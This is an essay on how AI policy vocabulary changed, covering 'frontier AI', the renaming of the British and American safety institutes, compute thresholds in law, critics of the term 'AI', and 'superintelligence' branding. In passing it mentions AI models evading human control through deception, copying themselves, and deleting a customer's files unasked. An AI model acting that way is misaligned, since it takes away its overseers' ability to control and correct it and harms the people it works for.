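In July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a different group proposed the name "frontier AI". The group included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as universities and policy institutes. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples of such capabilities were helping to design chemical or biological weapons, producing persuasive disinformation for particular audiences, and evading human control.

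"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" gave three reasons for special rules: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is available, and the capabilities can spread quickly. The paper proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to the government, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly including licenses.

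By this definition, a very capable model that clearly couldn't threaten public safety would not be frontier AI. The British government soon adopted a definition based on capability alone, which covered any general-purpose model as good as the best existing ones. That definition is easier to apply, but the models it covers change whenever somebody releases a better one.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was both a "foundation model" and "frontier AI". The first term draws attention to the products built on a model and the people they affect, and the second to what the most advanced model might enable someone to do. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023, recommends simulating threats. In one such test, novices attempt steps in making a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some without. The difference between the two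 groups' success rates measures how much the model adds to the danger.

The companies proposed rules that would apply mainly to themselves, which is some evidence against the view that they chose the name to draw attention away from harm their products were already doing. Critics suspected that they wanted to burden smaller competitors. This is possible, but rules limited to the most advanced models would be a poor way to do it. The change in capabilities also mattered. GPT-3 would have been little help to someone making a weapon, but by 2023 it was worth testing whether newer models could help.

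### AI ethics against AI safety

By then, two groups of researchers were arguing about which risks deserved attention. Those who said they worked on "AI ethics" mostly studied discrimination and other harms from systems already in use, and accountability for those harms. Those who said they worked on "AI safety" mostly studied how to make advanced systems reliable and keep them under control, and many feared a catastrophe.

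The quarrel became very public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In its letter, the institute asked whether people should risk losing control of civilization. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter fed fear about imaginary minds and ignored the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies.

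Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use the name "distraction argument" for the claim that work on unlikely disasters uses up money, talent and attention that could help people whom AI is harming now. The "scoping argument" is their name for a common complaint from the other side, that demands for justice or inclusion may be right but an engineer can't easily turn them into changes to a model.

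The distraction argument depends on whether the two groups compete for the same resources. Officials have limited time, and a summit about weapons leaves them less time for welfare software. It is less clear that the groups compete for money. The donors who paid for Yudkowsky's institute cared about extinction, and there is little reason to think they would otherwise have paid for audits of credit scores.

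To measure the divide, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. They used the keywords to sort these into papers purely about safety (2,874), purely about ethics (2,959) or mixed (609). They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations took place within one community. They could connect only 16.9 percent of the pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher through five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels at random among the same people.

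This shows a real gap, but Roytburg and Miller go too far in calling the structure "deeply insular", since 51 percent of authors with at least two papers counted as mixed. The finding that a few people connect the two communities is also weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1 percent of authors were on 58 percent of the shortest routes between the two sides, but shuffling the labels only lowered the figure to 52.9 percent. Most of that concentration exists because a few researchers write papers with nearly everyone.

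Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied how AI ethics and AI safety papers treated each other's field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, then used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. They classified 95.4 percent of the papers as "disengagement". Only 32 papers tried to discredit the other field, and ethics papers were more likely to do so than safety papers. Another 59 tried to build common ground.

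Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their lowest score means only that a paper never mentions the other field. Someone testing a face-recognition system for bias may have no reason to discuss loss of control. Fewer than one paper in 100 attacked the other field, so the quarrel was much louder in newspapers and on social media than in the research. The two fields also shared worries about transparency, results that nobody can reproduce, and weak regulation.

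The two names made it easier for a government to keep one set of concerns and drop the other, as the British government did in 2025.

### One British team, four names

In April 2023, the British government started a team to work on foundation models, and it changed the team's name three times in the next 22 months.

| Name | From | Main job | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce | April 2023 | Help Britain build and use safe foundation models | £100 million to start |
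| Frontier AI Taskforce | September 2023 | Assess risks from the most advanced models | The same £100 million |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Test models and study risks from bias to loss of control | The taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until 2030, if still needed |
| AI Security Institute | February 2025 | Study serious risks to national security and from crime | £66 million in 2025–26 |

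The team's work changed most early on. Ministers first presented the team partly as a way for Britain to develop its own AI, but by September 2023 it was recruiting people to test other countries' models. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June 2023, the department had one full-time researcher on frontier AI. By spring 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical staff.

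Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the last change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the Home Office, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same announcement, Kyle promised the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start.

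They were only partly right. As eWeek pointed out, the government had set the institute up in 2023 to "explore all the risks", including social harms. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 study of AI governance, argues that the change removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope and gave affected people less opportunity to challenge its work. AI Now, a research institute that studies the power of technology companies, objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. It warned that using frontier models for defense could itself endanger national security, because the models are vulnerable to cyberattacks.

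But the institute kept working on loss of control. Ten days after the announcement, the government told Parliament that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The AI Security Institute still tests leading models before release. It also studies whether models behave as intended, whether people can control a model that doesn't, and whether a model could copy itself or evade control. It has more than 100 technical staff. Its recent publications include a comparison of models' hacking abilities and a study in the journal Science of how chatbots persuade people.

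This doesn't fit the usual meaning of the words. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses "safety" for accidental harm and "security" for deliberate attacks. A model that deceives its developers without any human attacker would normally come under safety. The problem hardly arises in Chinese, because *anquan* means both. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) cites the British institute in arguing that Chinese engineers need a separate word for security.

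Politics explains the timing of the name change better than any discovery about AI. Three days before Kyle's speech, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government also wanted AI companies to invest, and announced an agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as the new name. "Security" was an easier word to use with Washington, and the institute's researchers on control gave up very little by adopting it.

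By September 2026 officials were using the word "safety" again. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) described Leung's new job as advising on "AI safety and security".

### The American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024. The institute drafted guidance on preventing the misuse of foundation models, signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and tested models from both companies with its British counterpart.

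The Trump administration began changing the institute's wording before it changed the name. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Wired did not report an order to stop using the terms, although people often describe the change that way. But a researcher who wanted to keep working with the government could easily infer that it was better to avoid them.

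In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security for far too long. CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems for hidden back doors and try to stop other countries from imposing "burdensome" rules on American technology.

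The word "demonstrable" in the remit could have mattered more than the new name, because a strict reading would have excluded loss of control until a model had shown it. A tester can demonstrate today that a model helps someone write malware, but loss of control is partly a worry about machines that nobody has built yet.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw the change as putting speed and competitiveness ahead of reducing long-term risks. At first, the evidence supported both views. CAISI continued testing, and in autumn 2025 it published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek's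 models that covered security flaws and Chinese propaganda as well as performance.

The center's situation later got much worse. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Officials recently asked the staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics affect the findings, while others hope it will bring the center more influence and money. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), three senior officials are supposed to move to the White House.

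The center was renamed again after the administration's September 2026 order on "Super Intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is still $10 million a year.

Both countries removed "safety" from their institute's name within four months of each other. The British institute kept publishing and hired more people, while the American one eventually stopped publishing. The American center's troubles came after firings, resignations and a dispute over who should manage it, so they are hard to blame on the earlier name change. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill to establish the center in law, which would make it harder for an administration to abolish.

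### From Bletchley to Delhi

The international summits also dropped the word "safety". Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks.

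France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The summit's declaration emphasized access, jobs and the environment. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, and a British spokesperson said the text did not deal well enough with national security. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, where safety was one of seven themes.

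*Position* (2026), a paper on how to verify claims about AI safety, lists the summit names alongside the British and American institutes. It argues that each change had its own cause, but that all moved public attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before companies release their models. That seems right about public attention. Each host chose a name that suited its plans, and France and India both wanted more AI at home.

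The institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, when its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* attributes the network's weakness to the American withdrawal from joint testing.

### Ten to the twenty-sixth

Most of these new names could only influence people, but "frontier" has also acquired a legal definition, based on the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model.

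A common rule of thumb, which the physicist Jared Kaplan helped to popularize in 2020, estimates that number from the size of the model and the amount of text:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

The parameters are the model's adjustable weights, and tokens are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, roughly 300 times as many as GPT-3.

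Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned 10²⁶ as an example of a possible threshold. In October 2023 President Biden used the same number in Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government about training runs above it and to share the results of their safety tests. The order used the term "dual-use foundation model", adding "dual-use" to Stanford's "foundation model". Its definition covered dangers from weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control through deception. It did not include bias, which the order dealt with elsewhere. President Trump revoked the order, including the reporting requirement, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

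That September, California's SB 53 brought back the threshold by defining a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with weapons or escaping its developer's control.

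With a numerical threshold, a company can know in advance whether the law will apply. Measuring danger directly is much harder, and a company might have to finish building a model before anyone could do it. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability, and it gets worse as methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would need 10²⁶ in 2025 and about 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The law would no longer cover it, even though it would be just as capable.

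Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. A model can therefore be among the best in the world without meeting California's definition of a "frontier model".

On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centers. If developers can build dangerous models with less computing, they may be able to do so in unmonitored centers. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, and that the most powerful may well have exceeded the threshold. Anthropic also publishes safety reports voluntarily. The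 law matters more for a company that wouldn't, and such a company could now build a very capable model without reaching the threshold.

California can change its definition, and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates every year from 2027. Officials could lower the computing threshold, but then the law would also cover weaker models that use computing inefficiently. The European Union's threshold for models with "systemic risk" is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

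Another option is to measure what the model has learned. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on "loss", which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each word, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word. If that probability is one half, the loss is about 0.69, and if it is nine tenths, about 0.11. A lower average loss means a better model, however much computing went into it.

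Kaplan shared Anthropic's figures and welcomed the discussion, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage where developers teach it to solve scientific problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

### Who pays for safety work now

Governments have become important funders since 2015, when Musk paid for the first grants. The British technology department planned to give the AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million a year after that until 2030 (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government added £120 million, equal to two years of the planned budget (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The institute also has more than £15 million for grants to other researchers. The American center's $10 million is about an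 eighth of the British institute's annual budget.

The British announcement also gives an idea of what "security" now includes. Its "AI Security" section contains £415 million of spending, of which only the institute's £120 million is mainly for testing AI systems. The remaining £295 million is for biological and cyber defenses, much of it for using AI to detect germs and find weaknesses in computer networks. A new virus detector doesn't make it easier to correct or stop an AI system, though these may be excellent projects. The same package provides £10 million a year to study AI's effect on jobs and has no item for bias.

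The best-known private donor is still Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Earlier that year it had invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research, nearly six times the size of the 2015 grant program. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, committed $25 billion in October 2025 to health research and "AI resilience". It didn't announce how much would go to each, so the whole sum can't be counted as safety funding.

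AI companies probably employ more safety researchers than anyone else, but outsiders can't easily check what they spend on safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It broke up the team less than a year later, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, complained that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic are also contributing in kind to Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory, with up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models, which makes them suppliers as well as donors.

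Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power, and that outside evaluators check the figures. This would help, but somebody would still have to decide what to count as safety. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it less likely to delete a customer's files but also easier to sell, so a company could count the work as either safety or product development.

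## Critics who refuse the name AI, 2019 to 2026

In 2025 the British and American governments took "safety" out of their institutes' names but kept "AI". Some critics thought "AI" was the word to drop. They argued that the term makes software sound as if it thinks, and that this helps companies sell the software and avoid blame for what it does.

In November 2019 Stefano Quintarelli, an Italian technologist and former member of parliament, made a deliberately silly proposal to the Nexa Center's mailing list in Turin. He suggested replacing the term AI with "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI. The next day another member, Giacomo (2019), objected that "learning" was still too human a word and that these were real programs, with bugs. He proposed that SALAMI stand for "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences" instead.

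In *The AI hype bubble is the new crypto hype bubble* (Pluralistic, March 2023), the writer Cory Doctorow explained that the joke is useful because people find it easier to keep a clear head when asked whether a SALAMI is intelligent, can write a novel or deserves human rights.

Whether a program can write a novel is a factual question, but a silly name like SALAMI makes the answer sound like no even if it is yes. "Can a SALAMI find a security flaw in a bank's software?" sounds just as ridiculous, and a bank that dismissed the question for that reason could lose a lot of money.

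### Georgetown's four rules

In March 2022 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown University's law school stopped using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work. Its executive director, Emily Tucker, explained the decision in *Artifice and Intelligence* (2022). She wrote that "artificial intelligence" now serves mainly to "obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize", which suits companies and governments that don't want people to look closely at their systems. She cited FrameWorks Institute research that found people thought of predictive algorithms as a kind of divination. They knew that an algorithm needs good data but seemed not to realize that somebody had built the algorithm.

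The center adopted four rules for what to write instead:

1. **Be specific about the technology.** Instead of saying that face recognition "uses artificial intelligence", say that companies use huge data sets to train algorithms to match pictures of faces.
2. **Say what outsiders can't find out, and why.** For example, companies advertise software that labels workers' emotions but treat its method as a trade secret.
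3. **Name the company.** States don't "use AI" to check the identities of people claiming unemployment benefits. They hire a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching program, Rekognition.
4. **Attribute actions to people, never to the technology.** "Machine training" is better than "machine learning", because it sounds like something a person does to a machine.

The third rule is probably the most useful, since someone who has lost their benefits can complain to ID.me or ask the state for its contract. The first rule can also expose exaggerated sales claims. AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning* cites Predictim, a company that claimed to use "advanced artificial intelligence" to score babysitters for bullying and "attitude". In plainer words, it ran their social-media posts through unreliable software that couldn't recognize irony. AI Myths also recommends replacing "AI"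 with "machine learning", a term Georgetown had rejected along with "AI".

The fourth rule helps assign blame but can get in the way of explanation. Suppose a program deletes a customer's files although nobody told it to. The company that sold it is responsible, but "the company deleted the files" leaves out what an engineer needs to know to stop it happening again. Even Samuel's checkers program ended up with weights he hadn't chosen.

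Other privacy lawyers share Georgetown's worry about who benefits from vague language. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, argue that talking about chatbots as if they were human and calling everything "AI" let large technology companies control the debate about regulation.

### "Applied statistics"

In a 2023 interview with the Financial Times, quoted by Grimmett, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang called "artificial intelligence" a poor choice of words and said he would have chosen "applied statistics". He added that nobody wants to use that term "because it's not as sexy". According to Gruber (2023), Chiang objected mainly to words such as "learn", "understand" and "know", and to chatbots that say "I". He thought they led even people who know how the systems work to see sparks of sentience in them.

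Some researchers partly agree with these critics. In 2021 Michael I. Jordan, a leading figure in machine learning, complained that people imagined computers had some kind of intelligent thought that was competing with humans (Slashdot, *Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says*). *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that describing AI in human terms helps produce the misunderstandings that hype depends on.

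"Applied statistics" is a fair description of how language models learn from text, but it would have been a bad name for the field. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that the methods that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s had no basis in statistics. MYCIN's rules and their certainty factors, for example, came from specialists' judgment.

A plain name also doesn't make a capable system harmless. I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking was applied statistics, and it helped the Allies sink submarines. Someone can know that a program works by statistics without knowing what it can do.

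In 2026 Ted Chiang argued in The Atlantic that AI is not conscious. 80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* replied that a mechanical description of a system's calculations can't settle whether it is conscious, since people could describe the brain in the same deflating way. The reply applies even more strongly to claims about AI's ability, which is much easier to test than consciousness.

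Chiang has also suggested that the fear of superintelligence comes from Silicon Valley's capitalists. In a 2017 essay quoted by Pluralistic, he wrote that they had imagined unchecked capitalism as a machine and created "a devil in their own image". Wiener's ruinous bottle factory fits this description well. But if companies can do great damage by pursuing a single goal, that seems like a reason to worry about machines that do the same.

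### *The AI Con*

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna went further, accusing the industry of a swindle in the title of their 2025 book, *The AI Con*. Bender summarized the argument in an encyclopedia article in 2026.

The critics' argument starts with how people understand language. Readers work out what an author meant from the words and from what they know about the author and the situation. When a machine produces fluent text, readers do the same thing out of habit and imagine a mind that isn't there, as ELIZA's users did in the 1960s. Companies can then sell the machine as nearly ready for any job that involves words.

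The name AI covers chatbots, programs that predict the shapes of proteins, and programs whose sellers claim they can tell from a photograph whether someone is a criminal. Bender argues that the shared name lets those sellers borrow credibility from chatbots.

Bender also thinks the name hides people. She cites an estimate that data work, such as labeling pictures, takes up about 80 percent of the effort in making a machine-learning product, and she says companies often pay very little for it. The name can also hide the people in charge. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and decide on public contracts, to prevent corruption. Bender replied that if these decisions need no judgment, an ordinary mechanical process could make them, and if they do, the politicians are shirking the job voters gave them.

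Rama's plan addressed a real problem, since human officials take bribes. But somebody has to write Diella's instructions, and a company that wants a contract could bribe that person instead.

Bender combines two older objections. Like Weizenbaum, whom she quotes, she thinks people shouldn't leave certain decisions to machines, and like Dreyfus, she doubts that the machines can do what their makers promise. She also wants to weaken the name's prestige. In *Calling All Mad Scientists* (2025), she asked scientists to stop calling their statistical modeling "AI", because doing so lent credibility to Elon Musk and DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. That would be hard for scientists who need grants, given how much more easily companies raise money under the name AI.

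One of Bender's claims is clearly out of date. She writes that the systems grouped under the name AI are all separate and "purpose-built", so the impression of one flexible machine is an illusion. That is true of face matching and many protein programs, but a single language model can translate, write software and summarize a contract.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, kept the name AI but tried to change what people expect from the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argued against treating AI as "a separate species". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They offered "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat AI.

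Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Emily Bender that people should be responsible for AI. Paul Ohm, a law professor who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, thinks the main lesson of their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, is that AI's future should not be left to the people now in charge. Cory Doctorow makes a similar demand in his latest book, according to Salon (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Bender and Doctorow about whether the machines work. In 2023 Doctorow called AI a solution in search of a problem and compared ChatGPT to a phone's autocomplete. Narayanan and Kapoor reserve the term "snake oil" mostly for software that claims to predict people's behavior, such as who will commit a crime or do well in a job. They expect language models to become very useful, but slowly. A hospital, for example, should save its money if Doctorow was right, but start working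 out how to use the technology safely if Narayanan and Kapoor are.

Their forecast depends on separating three stages. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. More computer chips can speed up invention, but the later stages depend on customers, habits and rules. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether a product made with it is useful.

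The history of medical AI supports this. MYCIN and MD Anderson's version of Watson both did well in early tests, but practical problems, such as incompatible medical records, kept them out of routine use.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that laws to prevent a superintelligence from causing a catastrophe would be premature. They compare writing such laws now to preparing for electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They write that if superintelligence ever arrives, people will then be better able to anticipate what comes next. They don't object to laws about harms from existing AI, such as deepfakes.

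Narayanan and Kapoor's case for waiting is the part of their argument most open to criticism, because waiting is sensible only if the danger arrives slowly, and a catastrophe may not require AI to spread widely. A law firm takes years to change its habits, but someone planning a cyberattack needs only one capable model. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is resilience, which means strengthening society's defenses so that it can absorb attacks and accidents. Britain's new spending on biological and cyber defenses fits this approach. Ohm thinks they rely on resilience too much and should say more about how AI will strengthen companies that are already too powerful.

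Ohm likes the label itself, partly because it puts the burden of proof on people who predict something unprecedented. But "normal" technologies can have strict rules. The builder of a nuclear power plant has to show that it is safe before switching it on, and nobody first has to prove that nuclear power is unprecedented.

The label "normal technology" suggests more than its authors mean, which is the same fault that critics find in "AI". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan's comments seem to allow for gradual progress over a few decades toward machines that can replace people in much of what they do. If so, the post argues, "normal" is the wrong word. Narayanan and Kapoor have explained that they meant normal in comparison with the extraordinary claims about AGI. That explanation answers the charge of inconsistency, but many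 people who repeat the slogan won't know it.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil* to *AI as Normal Technology*. They said they were shifting their focus from AI's present and near-term effects to its medium-term future.

Opponents have produced counter-slogans. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote "AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology". "AI is Not Normal Technology", a 2026 essay by oliviahelens, argues that "AI as Normal Technology" is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. This may be right about some readers, but it doesn't show that Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong.

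### Criti-hype, and doom as advertising

Critics can also unintentionally help a company sell its product. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, called this "criti-hype": criticism that accepts a technology's hype and adds to it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on software sold for impossible tasks, gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who warned that governments could use emotion-recognition systems to pick out dissidents very accurately. His warning repeated the sellers' main claim. If the software can't read emotions, the danger is that police will trust it anyway and arrest people at random. ProPublica avoided this mistake with COMPAS by counting the program's errors.

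Doctorow applied the idea to talk of extinction. He suspected that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others like him were boasting that they had made something powerful enough to destroy humanity and were wise enough to look after it. A Vice podcast episode from the same period made the accusation in its title, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*.

Such talk could help a company, since the power it describes may impress investors and officials may ask the company for advice. But the fear is much older than the products. Wiener and Good had no AI to sell when they gave their warnings, and Yudkowsky's institute lived on donations. IBM, which did sell AI, tried to calm people's fears, presumably because its executives thought fear was bad for business. OpenAI sells to different people in a different period, so this history doesn't clear Altman, but it shows that frightening people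 isn't an obvious way to sell software.

A warning can be true even if it is also advertising. An arms company that says its new bomb could flatten a city is promoting the bomb, but the city's residents should still worry. Someone has to test the bomb or check the physics to find out whether the claim is true, because the company's motives can't show that. A separate complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, which researchers have tested in an experiment.

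Vinsel advises readers to ignore predictions and look at the present. In the abstract of his 2023 MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, he points to the bad record of people who forecast the effects of technology. That is fair, but people who forecast failure have a bad record too. Roger Schank, for example, predicted in 2015 that an AI winter was coming soon. A critic who treats every claim about what AI can do as hype will sometimes dismiss a true one, and doing so is risky if the ability is dangerous.

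### After the results of 2026

In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and engineers used them to rewrite very large programs in days. The label "autocomplete" no longer seems useful for understanding the limits of these systems, and it was always incomplete because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

These results are also a problem for Bender's explanation of why language models seem intelligent. A human reader may imagine a mind behind a fluent conversation, but some of the new proofs passed computer programs that check every logical step, regardless of how fluent the writing is. Software can be tested similarly by checking whether it runs properly. People can still deny that any of this is intelligence, but then they are arguing about a word. Under any name, a system that can find a flaw in a proof may also be able to find one in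 a bank's security.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view holds up better. New theorems are inventions in their sense, and mathematics is an unusually easy field for a machine to enter, because a proof needs no customers, regulators or compatible medical records. The software results are harder to reconcile with their view. Narayanan's slides gave individuals making simple apps as an example of early adoption, and companies have since gone far beyond that. Still, programmers can adopt a new tool in an afternoon and easily test its output, which hospitals and courts can't do.

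The critics' argument about responsibility applies even if the machines work well. A company that gives a program access to customers' accounts has made a choice, and that choice matters more when the program is more capable. Georgetown's rules about naming the company and admitting what outsiders can't find out are as useful for a good system as for a bad one. Bender's demand that buyers see evidence for the particular product they are paying for is equally useful in both cases.

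Her complaint about grouping unrelated products together has become more important. A company that claims to read job applicants' emotions from a video can call its software AI, the same name used for systems that prove theorems. As those systems prove more theorems, the name will impress employers more, although a proof in number theory is no evidence that anyone can read emotions from a face.

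## The US government's "Super Intelligence" order, 2025 to 2026

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump ordered the US executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which he complained makes the technology sound fake. Emily Bender and Cory Doctorow objected to the name for nearly the opposite reason, that it makes software sound cleverer than it is. By the time of the order, companies had spent two years turning the one-word "superintelligence" from a term for a danger into a product name.

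### From warning to product

After Bostrom's 2014 book, people mostly used "superintelligence" for something to fear. OpenAI still used it that way in 2023, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led its team on controlling superintelligence. Sutskever left in May 2024, and the next month he and two partners started the company Safe Superintelligence. They promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". By April 2025 investors valued the company at about $32 billion, although it had no product to sell.

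In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs, without the word "Safe" in its name, which had kept some of the old warning. He put Alexandr Wang, until then the head of the data-labeling company Scale AI, in charge. The organization combined a new research group with Meta's existing AI product teams and the research laboratory that Facebook had opened in 2013. People in the existing groups kept the same jobs in a department with a grander name.

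Zuckerberg's essay *Personal Superintelligence*, posted that July, promised everyone a superintelligence that would help them reach their goals and be better friends. He expected people to use it largely through devices such as glasses. He devoted two sentences to new safety concerns. If Meta ever builds a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, it will have more important effects than making glasses more useful.

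The name was probably meant for researchers and investors as much as for customers. Meta was trying to hire people away from its rivals, reportedly with some pay packages worth more than $100 million, and an ambitious name helps with recruiting. Microsoft formed its own superintelligence team in November 2025. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports that by the following autumn Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, was calling data centers "superintelligence factories".

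The old meaning survived alongside the new one, and sometimes the same person used both. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a recent warning from Wang, an executive whose department is named after superintelligence. Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

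### The call for a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2015 open letter on robust and beneficial AI, replied to the companies on 22 October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, fellow deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. More than 100,000 other people have also signed.

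The institute kept the word "superintelligence" out of its 2015 letter but put it in the title ten years later. In 2015, a demand to prohibit superintelligence would have sounded like a demand to prohibit something out of a philosophy book. The companies had since made the word easier to use, and by 2025 Meta had a department for superintelligence.

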